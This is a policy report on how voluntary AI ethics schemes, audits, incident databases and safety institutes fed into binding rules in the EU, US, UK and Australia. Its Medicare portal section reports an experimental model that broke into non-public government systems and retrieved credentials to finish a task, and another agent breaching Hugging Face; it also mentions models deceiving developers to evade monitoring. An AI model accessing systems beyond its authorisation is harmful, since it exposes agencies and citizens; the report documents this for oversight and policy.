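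Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit of its AI, and published their account in 2022. Much of the earlier research had focused on metrics and ways of displaying results, but AstraZeneca's main difficulties were organisational. The company had to apply the same standards across largely independent units, decide which systems the audit covered, persuade staff to change how they worked, and find out whether these efforts had improved outcomes. The study covered one large, willing company, which had funded Mökander's doctoral research, but a smaller or less willing company would probably have found the process no easier.

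In another trial, Roberto Zicari and colleagues (2021) used the EU's Ethics Guidelines directly, assembling philosophers, lawyers, doctors and engineers to assess software in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to a possible cardiac arrest. In an earlier randomised trial, the software had recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but dispatchers who received its alerts did no better than those who didn't, which an accuracy test alone would not have shown.

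The team also raised questions that a technical test would have missed, such as whether the software should advise dispatchers or control them, and how far its designers had allowed for differences between callers. But the result was a careful discussion of trade-offs by a large group of experts, and a second team repeating the process could not expect to reach the same verdict. This discussion may be more useful than a certificate to a hospital deciding whether to keep the software, while a notified body that has to approve or reject a product needs a narrower method.

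### ISO/IEC 42001 and the notified bodies

The voluntary period's nearest equivalent to an auditable standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023. It is a management standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. A company writes an AI policy, sets objectives, assesses its risks and works through a list of 38 controls, giving reasons for any it leaves out. An outside auditor can certify the result and then returns for regular checks. The suggested objectives include fairness, transparency and accountability, so terms from the ethics principles reached a document that auditors use.

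The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 would not satisfy Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in what their management systems are for. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can include uncertainty about a company's own goals, such as its sales or reputation. The Act defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. A recruitment firm could therefore hold a valid certificate after carefully managing the risks to itself, without doing enough to protect the applicants its tool rejects.

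An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has some value under EN 18286. According to iTeh's catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286*, an annex matched the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so certified companies can probably reuse some of their procedures and records. The annex shows that the drafters compared the two texts, but not that they built one from the other, so on this evidence they adapted the international standard at most.

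Few outside auditors are ready. In March 2026 the Dutch accreditation council approved DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, to assess biometric AI systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them into categories. Two weeks later it gave the British standards company BSI (2026) a temporary accreditation for the same three kinds of system. Accreditation means that a national body has confirmed the auditor's competence, but a government must still designate the company as a notified body before it can issue certificates under the Act. Neither company announced a designation.

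Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation might not start until early 2027. Its members would have less than two years to obtain their own approval and assess the AI in medical devices, and it predicted bottlenecks. The association represents companies that want faster approval, but the timetable supports its concern. Legislators have since allowed notified bodies under other product laws to assess AI in those products for 18 months, on certain conditions. That permission began on 27 July 2026 and expires about six months before the duties for such products begin. Any body that wants to continue after it expires will need a full designation.

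The EU is getting its AI auditors from the product safety system, which is also the source of the AI Act's structure. DEKRA and BSI, for example, gained their experience with machinery, electronics and medical equipment.

### New York City required the audits first

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, when there was no agreed way to audit hiring tools. The law covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using it. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

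The department itself had to define the audit, in rules it completed three months earlier. It chose the impact ratio, a calculation from US employment law that divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 800 women. The rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a federal rule of thumb from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but the city set no minimum. Local Law 144 therefore allows the employer to publish its 0.75 and keep using the tool.

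Less than two years after the law passed, city officials had produced a calculation that any competent auditor can repeat. It covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and an auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, J. Nathan Matias and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, which covers only tools that an employer relies on alone, weights above every other factor or uses to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool, has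 decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or is ignoring them.

Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with these audits. Auditors had struggled to get data from employers and software suppliers. The law's definitions, including who counts as an independent auditor, were unclear, so the industry had to settle them in practice.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

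Running a voluntary scheme first would probably have shown New York the problems with data, which troubled the auditors from the start. But it would not have fixed the helpline, and it might not have exposed the gap in the law's scope, because firms have no reason to argue that they fall outside a scheme they chose to join.

### A voluntary code that became testable

In October 2018 the UK government published a voluntary security code for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras, speakers and baby monitors. The first of its 13 guidelines was to stop using default passwords, which attackers had used two years earlier to take over hundreds of thousands of devices and knock major websites offline.

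ETSI, another European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code in February 2019 and turned it into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard breaks the guidelines into 33 requirements and 35 recommendations. In 2021 ETSI added a document on how to test a device against them, which let laboratories judge whether a particular camera complied.

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. Only three of the 13 guidelines became law.

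| Guideline | The 2018 code | Binding since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passwords | No universal default passwords | Each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user |
| 2. Security flaws | Give the public a contact for reporting flaws, and act on reports promptly | Publish a contact, and say when people who report a flaw will hear back |
| 3. Updates | Keep software updated, and publish how long updates will continue | Publish the minimum period for updates |

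Only the password rule remained largely unchanged. The duty to keep software updated became a duty to tell buyers how long updates will last, with no minimum, so a maker that promises one year of updates can comply by telling buyers that.

The government had listed the guidelines in order of priority in 2018 and expected the first three to bring the largest benefits soonest. In 2019 it consulted on a compulsory security label, a law based on the top three, and a law based on all 13. It chose the law based on the top three, as a baseline that ministers could add to later.

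These guidelines were also the easiest to enforce. An inspector can find a shared password or a missing web page in minutes, whether the product is a doorbell or a fridge. Another guideline is that systems should be resilient to outages. Checking that requires a laboratory and a judgement about how much resilience a doorbell needs.

The government wrote the carry-over into the regulations, which name particular provisions of EN 303 645 and treat a manufacturer that meets them as complying. Few other voluntary codes can be traced into law so clearly. Manufacturers had been slow to follow the code while it was voluntary. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that the share of manufacturers with a public way to report flaws rose from about a tenth in 2018 to about a quarter in 2022. Companies that break the rules now risk fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide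 revenue, whichever is higher.

Some of the ten guidelines that stayed voluntary may reach British manufacturers through EU law. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers will have to limit the ways an attacker can get into a device and actually supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Most of the Act's duties begin in December 2027. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the standard to 18 November 2026, so device makers have about a year to work with it before then.

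## Incident records before and after reporting became compulsory

Regulators need to know what goes wrong after a system passes its checks. For most of the voluntary period, the only public records of AI failures were collections of news stories.

### Three databases and their sources

The computer scientist Sean McGregor launched the AI Incident Database with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, in November 2020. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), he argued that aviation had become safer by keeping a shared record of its failures and that AI had no such record. Anyone can submit a link to a published report. Editors decide whether the report describes a harm or near miss involving an AI system, and they group all reports of the same event under one number.

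Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, had started a similar list in 2019, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Its scope is wider because it includes controversies in which nobody was harmed, such as a public row over a facial recognition system. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor followed in November 2023. Its software scans about 150,000 English-language news articles a day, picks out those that seem to describe an AI incident, groups them by event and labels them.

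| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the entries | Editors, from public submissions | Editors and volunteers | Software |
| Main source | News articles | News articles, research, court cases | News articles only |
| Size | Over 1,000 incidents by 2025 | Over 1,000 entries | Thousands, with a few hundred more in a typical month |
| Main fields | Date, description, alleged developer, alleged deployer, alleged victims | Date, country, sector, developer, operator, purpose, what brought it to light | Date, country, industry, type and severity of harm |

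None of the three databases sorts its entries by whether the responsible company came forward, so an exact split between companies and the press isn't available. Their methods leave little doubt, though, that most entries come from the press. By design, the OECD monitor includes no direct company reports. In the other two, a company normally appears as a source only if it has already published something about its own failure, and few companies do. The AI Incident Database uses the word "alleged" in its fields because its editors usually have a journalist's account and no access to the system.

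The resulting records are biased in predictable ways. Journalists are likely to cover a chatbot that insults a customer, while a hiring tool that ranks older applicants lower may never be noticed, even by the applicants. English-speaking countries and famous companies are over-represented. Technical detail is scarce because reporters seldom learn which version of a model was running or which safeguards were on. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth and colleagues, 2024), which draws on more than 750 incidents, concludes that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Editors also struggle to decide what counts as one incident when a tool slightly harms thousands of people over several years.

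Trends in the incident counts are hard to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 123 incidents for 2023 in the AI Incident Database. The next year's edition counted 233 for 2024 and reported a 56.4% rise, which implies 149 for 2023. Presumably the database's editors had added 26 incidents from 2023 in the meantime. The OECD's software finds more incidents in one busy month than those editors recorded in all of 2024. That gap largely reflects the difference in methods and is very weak evidence of how often AI causes harm.

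### The OECD's common form

In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a standard voluntary form for any government or organisation. Seven of its 29 fields are mandatory, mostly basics such as a title and a description. The optional fields cover details such as the people affected, the industry, the data and the model. The OECD based the form on its own scheme for classifying AI systems, its incidents monitor, its portal for product recalls and McGregor's AI Incident Database, which was also voluntary.

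The OECD's influence on binding rules is much weaker. When the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious incidents in September 2025, it said it wanted to align with the OECD's monitor and framework. If the fields remain in the final template, the OECD's form will count as adapted. California's legislators wrote their own short list, which requires a developer to give the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Any incident form would include the first two, and the OECD's framework has no close equivalent to the last.

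The definitions show influence in the opposite direction, from legislation to voluntary frameworks. In May 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harms including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of rights. The Commission had used that phrase, and two of those harms, in its proposed AI Act three years earlier. The Commission's wording had a model in the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to death or serious harm.

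The AI Act's reporting deadlines also came from the medical devices law, which gives a manufacturer 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone died and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the AI Act has limits of 15, 10 and two days. The 2021 proposal kept the words "might have led" from the medical definition, but legislators later dropped them, so makers of high-risk AI have no duty to report near misses.

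### What companies must now report

| Rule | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches across countries | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
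| AI Act, Article 55: the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; the EU's code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
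| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under Article 73 the maker must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The periods in the table are maximums, counted from the day the maker learns of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the inquiry.

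The Commission's draft guidance discusses the word "indirectly" at length. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment, the maker must report a serious incident, even though a person made the final decision. Without that interpretation, makers of hiring, credit and diagnostic tools could blame the human in almost every case.

California's definition is narrower. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

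- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authority, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, in broad terms one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

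Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition in June 2025, which included a model acting on its own without a user's request if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature then negotiated a final version that largely adopted California's definitions but kept a shorter deadline.

No official counts of these reports have been published yet. The high-risk duties on which Article 73 depends start in December 2027, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's duty has applied since January 2026, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual summary until January 2027. Because the summary must be anonymous and aggregated, there may be little to publish when only a few companies are covered.

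An older American rule gives a better idea of what mandatory reporting can produce. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Within a year it had published data on 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance and 130 of cars with automated driving systems, all reported by the companies.

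These records had biases too. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes, partly because its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The regulator warned against using the totals to compare companies. But unlike any news database, the records gave investigators a list of crashes with the vehicle, the software and the company's own account, and investigators had a legal right to ask for more.

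### The Medicare portal breach

Australia's proposed duty to report incidents, which has no precursor in its 2024 guardrails, followed the breach of the Medicare statistics portal.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had difficulty finding the figure, so it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia, and looked for it in internal files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Gibson (2026) reproduces much of the company's account in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

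The dates come mainly from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out these messages in order.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the portal | |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
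| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 4 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 4 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 4 |

OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of the summer. It found out only because another of its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which led the company to review billions of training and evaluation runs. The review also found activity at three other Australian bodies: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

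The 29 days after 12 August are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate and give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. When it did send its notice, at 2.42am, it used an address for tips from the public. The Straits Times reports that staff checked that address only once a day, and nobody saw the notice for almost 36 hours.

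The wait didn't produce an accurate account either. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Nearly three weeks later, its public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia, as Gibson's reproduction shows. A company under a duty to report early and correct later, as Article 73 allows, would have had less reason to wait for a final version, and officials would have expected the first report to change.

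OpenAI also decided what was serious enough to disclose. It judged that the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not qualify, because it "seemed consistent with public access". That may well be right, since the downloaded material appears to have been public, but OpenAI's statement also mentions failed attempts to get past access controls there. Because reporting was voluntary, the institute had to rely on the company's judgment.

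### What the review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review on 24 September. The review's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties, thresholds and pathways, and whether existing penalties were adequate. PM&C worked with the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia, so some of the reviewers were examining their own response.

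PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that OpenAI's "initial timeliness and method of disclosure" were inadequate, and that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks rather than an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. The review predicts more such incidents and cites comparable ones outside Australia that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed.

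Several of the 18 recommendations bear directly on reporting:

- Recommendation 1 is to exchange more information with frontier developers, including through secondments and technical placements.
- Recommendation 3, to consider compulsory reporting, specifies that it should be "time-bound".
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers and others who disclose them.
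- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, or a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model.

The wording of the last two recommendations comes from Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which quotes the government's list. Other recommendations concern the federal government's own crisis procedures and the security of its systems, including the replacement of old technology in its agencies.

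On 10 November, when the government accepted all the recommendations, Albanese went further than recommendation 3 by promising to make notification mandatory. He has not set a threshold, a deadline or a format. When reporters asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian.

That question matters because existing rules elsewhere would probably not have required anyone to report the breach. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and this was an unreleased general-purpose model. The EU's code of practice gives developers of the most capable models five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is arguable whether this one qualifies, since it happened to a system outside the EU. California's law was in force at the time and covers models that a company uses only internally. But nobody was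 killed or injured, and OpenAI's account describes a model that got past a website's defences, not one that deceived OpenAI. On the published facts, the company probably had no duty to report the breach to Californian officials.

A deadline would also have shortened only part of the delay. If California's 15 days had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. New York's 72 hours would have expired on 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, when the company did not know about the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff at once. That kind of monitoring may be more useful to a regulator than a shorter deadline. A single official recipient would have saved most of the nine days the news took to pass between officials in Canberra.

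The incident databases had little influence on the proposed duty. They could not have recorded the breach before 23 September, because no journalist knew about it. The review drew on a cyber security law for its ideas on protection. Its terms of reference also mention Australia's work towards common international standards for incident reporting, and that work is the most likely way for the OECD's form to enter the bill.

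### Why pilots report their own mistakes

McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation, which has a voluntary scheme that does collect first-hand accounts. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

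The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a reporting programme of its own. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. A report goes through these steps:

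1. The reporter describes what happened and puts a name and contact details on a separate identification strip.
2. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report, and may call the reporter with questions.
3. If they see an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it, without naming the reporter.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
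5. The anonymous report goes into NASA's files, and many reports enter a public database.

NASA keeps the identities of people who file reports confidential. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

The limited immunity applies to violations the FAA discovers by other means. Suppose a controller reports that a pilot strayed from an assigned altitude. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can show a strip proving that a report went to NASA within 10 days. The violation must be inadvertent and not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. Pilots who make honest mistakes therefore have a selfish reason to describe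 them in detail within days.

The AI databases could not offer similar immunity because there was no penalty to waive. A company that reported its own failure would have faced bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. Immunity works in aviation because binding rules and a regulator with the power to suspend licences existed first. The aviation scheme also runs alongside compulsory reporting. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, while NASA's system collects the near misses below that threshold.

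NASA's reports are also biased, because people choose whether to file and those who fear a penalty file most readily. NASA therefore cautions that the number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs. But analysts use the reports mainly to find hazards, and a few detailed accounts of a confusing approach chart can be enough to identify one.

Copying the scheme for frontier AI would be difficult. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, and an unnamed report could have come from any of them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and anyone in the industry could guess which one had lost control of an agent in a Medicare portal. A scheme for individual engineers might work better, because hiding the employee's identity would matter more than hiding the company's, but the employer would have only a few people to suspect.

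Australian law already has one half of the aviation arrangement, protection for those who report. Under the "limited use" rules that parliament passed in 2024, a company that tells the Australian Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a cyber incident can generally expect that regulators will not use that information against it. Regulators can still act on the company's conduct using evidence they obtain elsewhere. Recommendation 4 suggests protections modelled on these for AI incidents and near misses. If the government adopts them alongside a duty to report serious incidents, the system will resemble aviation's, except that developers would report directly to the government, without a neutral intermediary like NASA.

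## Staff and institutions that outlasted the voluntary period

Whoever receives an incident report in Canberra will have to understand it, perhaps test the model involved, and decide whether the company broke the law. Few people can do all of this. A lawyer who can turn human oversight into a legal duty may not know how to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, and an engineer who does may never have run an investigation that a company's lawyers will contest. Governments therefore need different specialists to draft rules, test systems and enforce the law. The voluntary period trained many drafters and, towards its end, some testers, but hardly any enforcers.

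### The drafters in Brussels

The EU's Ethics Guidelines carried the authority of outside experts, but officials of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's technology department, ran the expert group that wrote them. Under the Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the department convened the meetings, appointed the heads of the two working groups and supplied the secretariat, which drafted the agendas and minutes. Letters to the group went to the department's Directorate A. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* classifies the group as informal and temporary, and its mandate ended in July 2020.

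The Commission founded the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026) and built it out of Directorate A. The office's director, Lucilla Sioli, had run that directorate. The office is still part of DG CONNECT, according to *Lucilla Sioli*, a short biography from the Innovative Health Initiative.

Some careers followed the same path. Gabriele Mazzini worked on the Commission's AI policy from its first strategy in April 2018, co-wrote the White Paper of 2020, and then designed and co-drafted the proposal for the AI Act, according to the European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*. He has since left the Commission. Laura Jugel helped prepare and negotiate the Act and now coordinates its implementation at the AI Office, where she works on which systems count as high-risk (EIPA's *Laura Jugel*). Two biographies can't show how many officials stayed, but they do show that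 the people who turned the Guidelines into law had earlier experience to draw on.

Only two of the 60 independent experts on the AI Office's scientific panel, the roboticist Raja Chatila and the computer scientist Fredrik Heintz, were members of the 2018 group. A third, Charlotte Stix, coordinated the group from inside the European Commission. The panel advises on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models and can alert the office to systemic risks. The Commission therefore looked for people who knew about cyber attacks, model evaluation and the measurement of computing power, subjects that had little to do with the Guidelines. Several panel members come from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which learned to test advanced models through voluntary agreements with the companies that make them.

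The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, is another link. In 2018 it and DG CONNECT started AI Watch, a project to monitor AI development in Europe, and its researchers later compared existing international standards with the requirements of the draft Act. It also hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023 to help enforce the EU's law on online platforms. The centre now takes part in the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. The centre's scientists support the AI Office from outside, so the office's staff numbers do not include them.

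Officials also kept the habit of testing documents with volunteers. In November 2026 the AI Office published a draft of the template for the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The template takes its structure from the article rather than the 2020 checklist, and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it. But the office invited organisations to volunteer to try it before it becomes compulsory, much as the Commission had sought volunteers to try the checklist in 2019.

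### Drafters in Canada and Australia

Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat is the clearest case of continuity, because the same office has written, maintained and reviewed the rules for federal departments since 2019. The industry department's work drafting the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lost its immediate use when the bill lapsed.

Researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, wrote the discussion paper that led to the country's 2019 principles. The government set up the National AI Centre inside CSIRO in 2021 and moved it to the industry department in 2024. The centre helped produce the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024 and published the Guidance for AI Adoption in 2025, so its staff probably know the guardrails, and the firms that tried them, better than anyone else in government.

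The government nevertheless gave the job of coordinating its new AI standards to the Office of AI in the prime minister's department. The Greens senator David Shoebridge told SBS News that the office would have no statutory powers and amounted to "a single door in [the prime minister's] office". His complaint is fair as far as protection goes, but the office can write standards without statutory powers. To do so it needs people who know what happened when companies tried the earlier standards, and it is not yet clear whether any will move over from the National AI Centre.

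The centre's experience may also be of limited use for the six duties announced in November, which concern frontier developers. Its staff spent years helping ordinary businesses, such as retailers buying chatbots, to adopt AI.

### Testing models by agreement in the UK

The UK learned to test advanced models by hiring engineers and asking companies for access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. The British government had created a taskforce that spring with £100 million. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

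According to an opinion article in European Business Review, the British institute has more than 150 staff, all working on advanced AI. The article's criticism is that one country has five times the EU's capacity "and does not even have a law to implement". The EU has since hired more staff, so the ratio is now lower, but its safety unit is still much smaller than the institute.

In a typical test, a company gives the institute's staff access to a model that is close to release. The staff ask it difficult questions in fields such as biology, set it tasks such as breaking into practice computer systems, and try to get past its safeguards. They then send the company their findings and sometimes publish a summary. In November 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published their joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which testers repeatedly got past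 the model's safeguards. The British institute has also released Inspect, its software for running such tests, for free, so other governments and companies don't have to build their own.

All of this depended on the companies' consent. In April 2024, five months after the summit, Politico reported that several leading developers had still not given the institute access to their models before release. The institute can't order a company to hand over a model, its training records or internal test results, and it can't delay a release if it finds something alarming. The company decides which version the testers see and for how long.

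Tests before release would not have covered the model involved in the breach of the Medicare statistics portal, because OpenAI never intended to release it. A regulator with legal powers could at least have asked what the company was running internally, if the law had covered internal use.

Singapore, Canada and Australia copied the British model with less money and fewer people, and none of their institutes can compel a company to do anything. In 2024 Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, so its testers work in a different organisation from the Monetary Authority's bank supervisors. Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years, mostly for research. The Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* gives that institute three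 tasks: evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks.

The institutes have also tested models together through an international network. The EU's AI Office took part in some of these exercises, so voluntary testing methods could plausibly reach a body that now enforces a law through this network. The office has not yet used these methods in any public investigation.

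The early ethics work contributed little to the AI safety institutes. Governments set them up from 2023 onwards in response to more powerful models, and staffed them largely with engineers and scientists. The expert panels, principles and checklists of 2017 to 2020 had produced few people who could test such models.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). Until then, the Commission had depended on companies' goodwill as much as the UK government did. When Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyber attacks earlier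 in 2026, the company offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that companies would have to comply with requests for access from August.

Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The European Commission's *European AI Office* gives a lower total of more than 125 and lists six units. Only two of these, on safety and on regulation and compliance, deal mainly with the Act. The other four mostly promote research, innovation and the use of AI in areas such as health.

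The office's tasks under the Act include:

- developing tests and benchmarks for general-purpose models
- deciding which models pose systemic risks
- drawing up codes of practice, guidelines and templates
- investigating companies and asking them to correct breaches
- helping 27 national governments apply the rules consistently

In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Three days later, the Associated Press reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office to monitor companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Yet in late September the New York Times counted about 40 people in the safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The extra staff may have joined other units or not yet arrived, or the 38 may have been largely the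 existing team. On the most generous reading, the office has about 180 people, perhaps half of whom work on enforcement.

The AI Office was also slow to fill its senior posts. It had no head of AI safety from its launch in June 2024 until December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. When he was appointed, the office still had no lead scientific adviser. The Commission evidently found it easier to fill a drafting job with its own staff than to recruit senior people who understand frontier models.

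The Swiss think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is about four times the size of the safety unit. This comparison slightly overstates the gap because lawyers in the compliance unit also work on these models, but the gap is large even when they are included.

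In the first publicly known use of the office's new position, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed afterwards. Campaigners and two members of the European Parliament responded with an open letter, which Uuk summarises, asking for staff who can check the companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. Checking the answers is the weak point, because an official can send questions without knowing much about models, but it takes an experienced tester to notice when an answer leaves something out.

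### National authorities under the AI Act

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, enforce most of the AI Act. Each member state has to name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale and can fine companies, and a notifying authority, which approves outside auditors. Many governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline, and legislators gave this as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

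The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, tracks the appointments. This was their status on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

| Status | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Both authorities named | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
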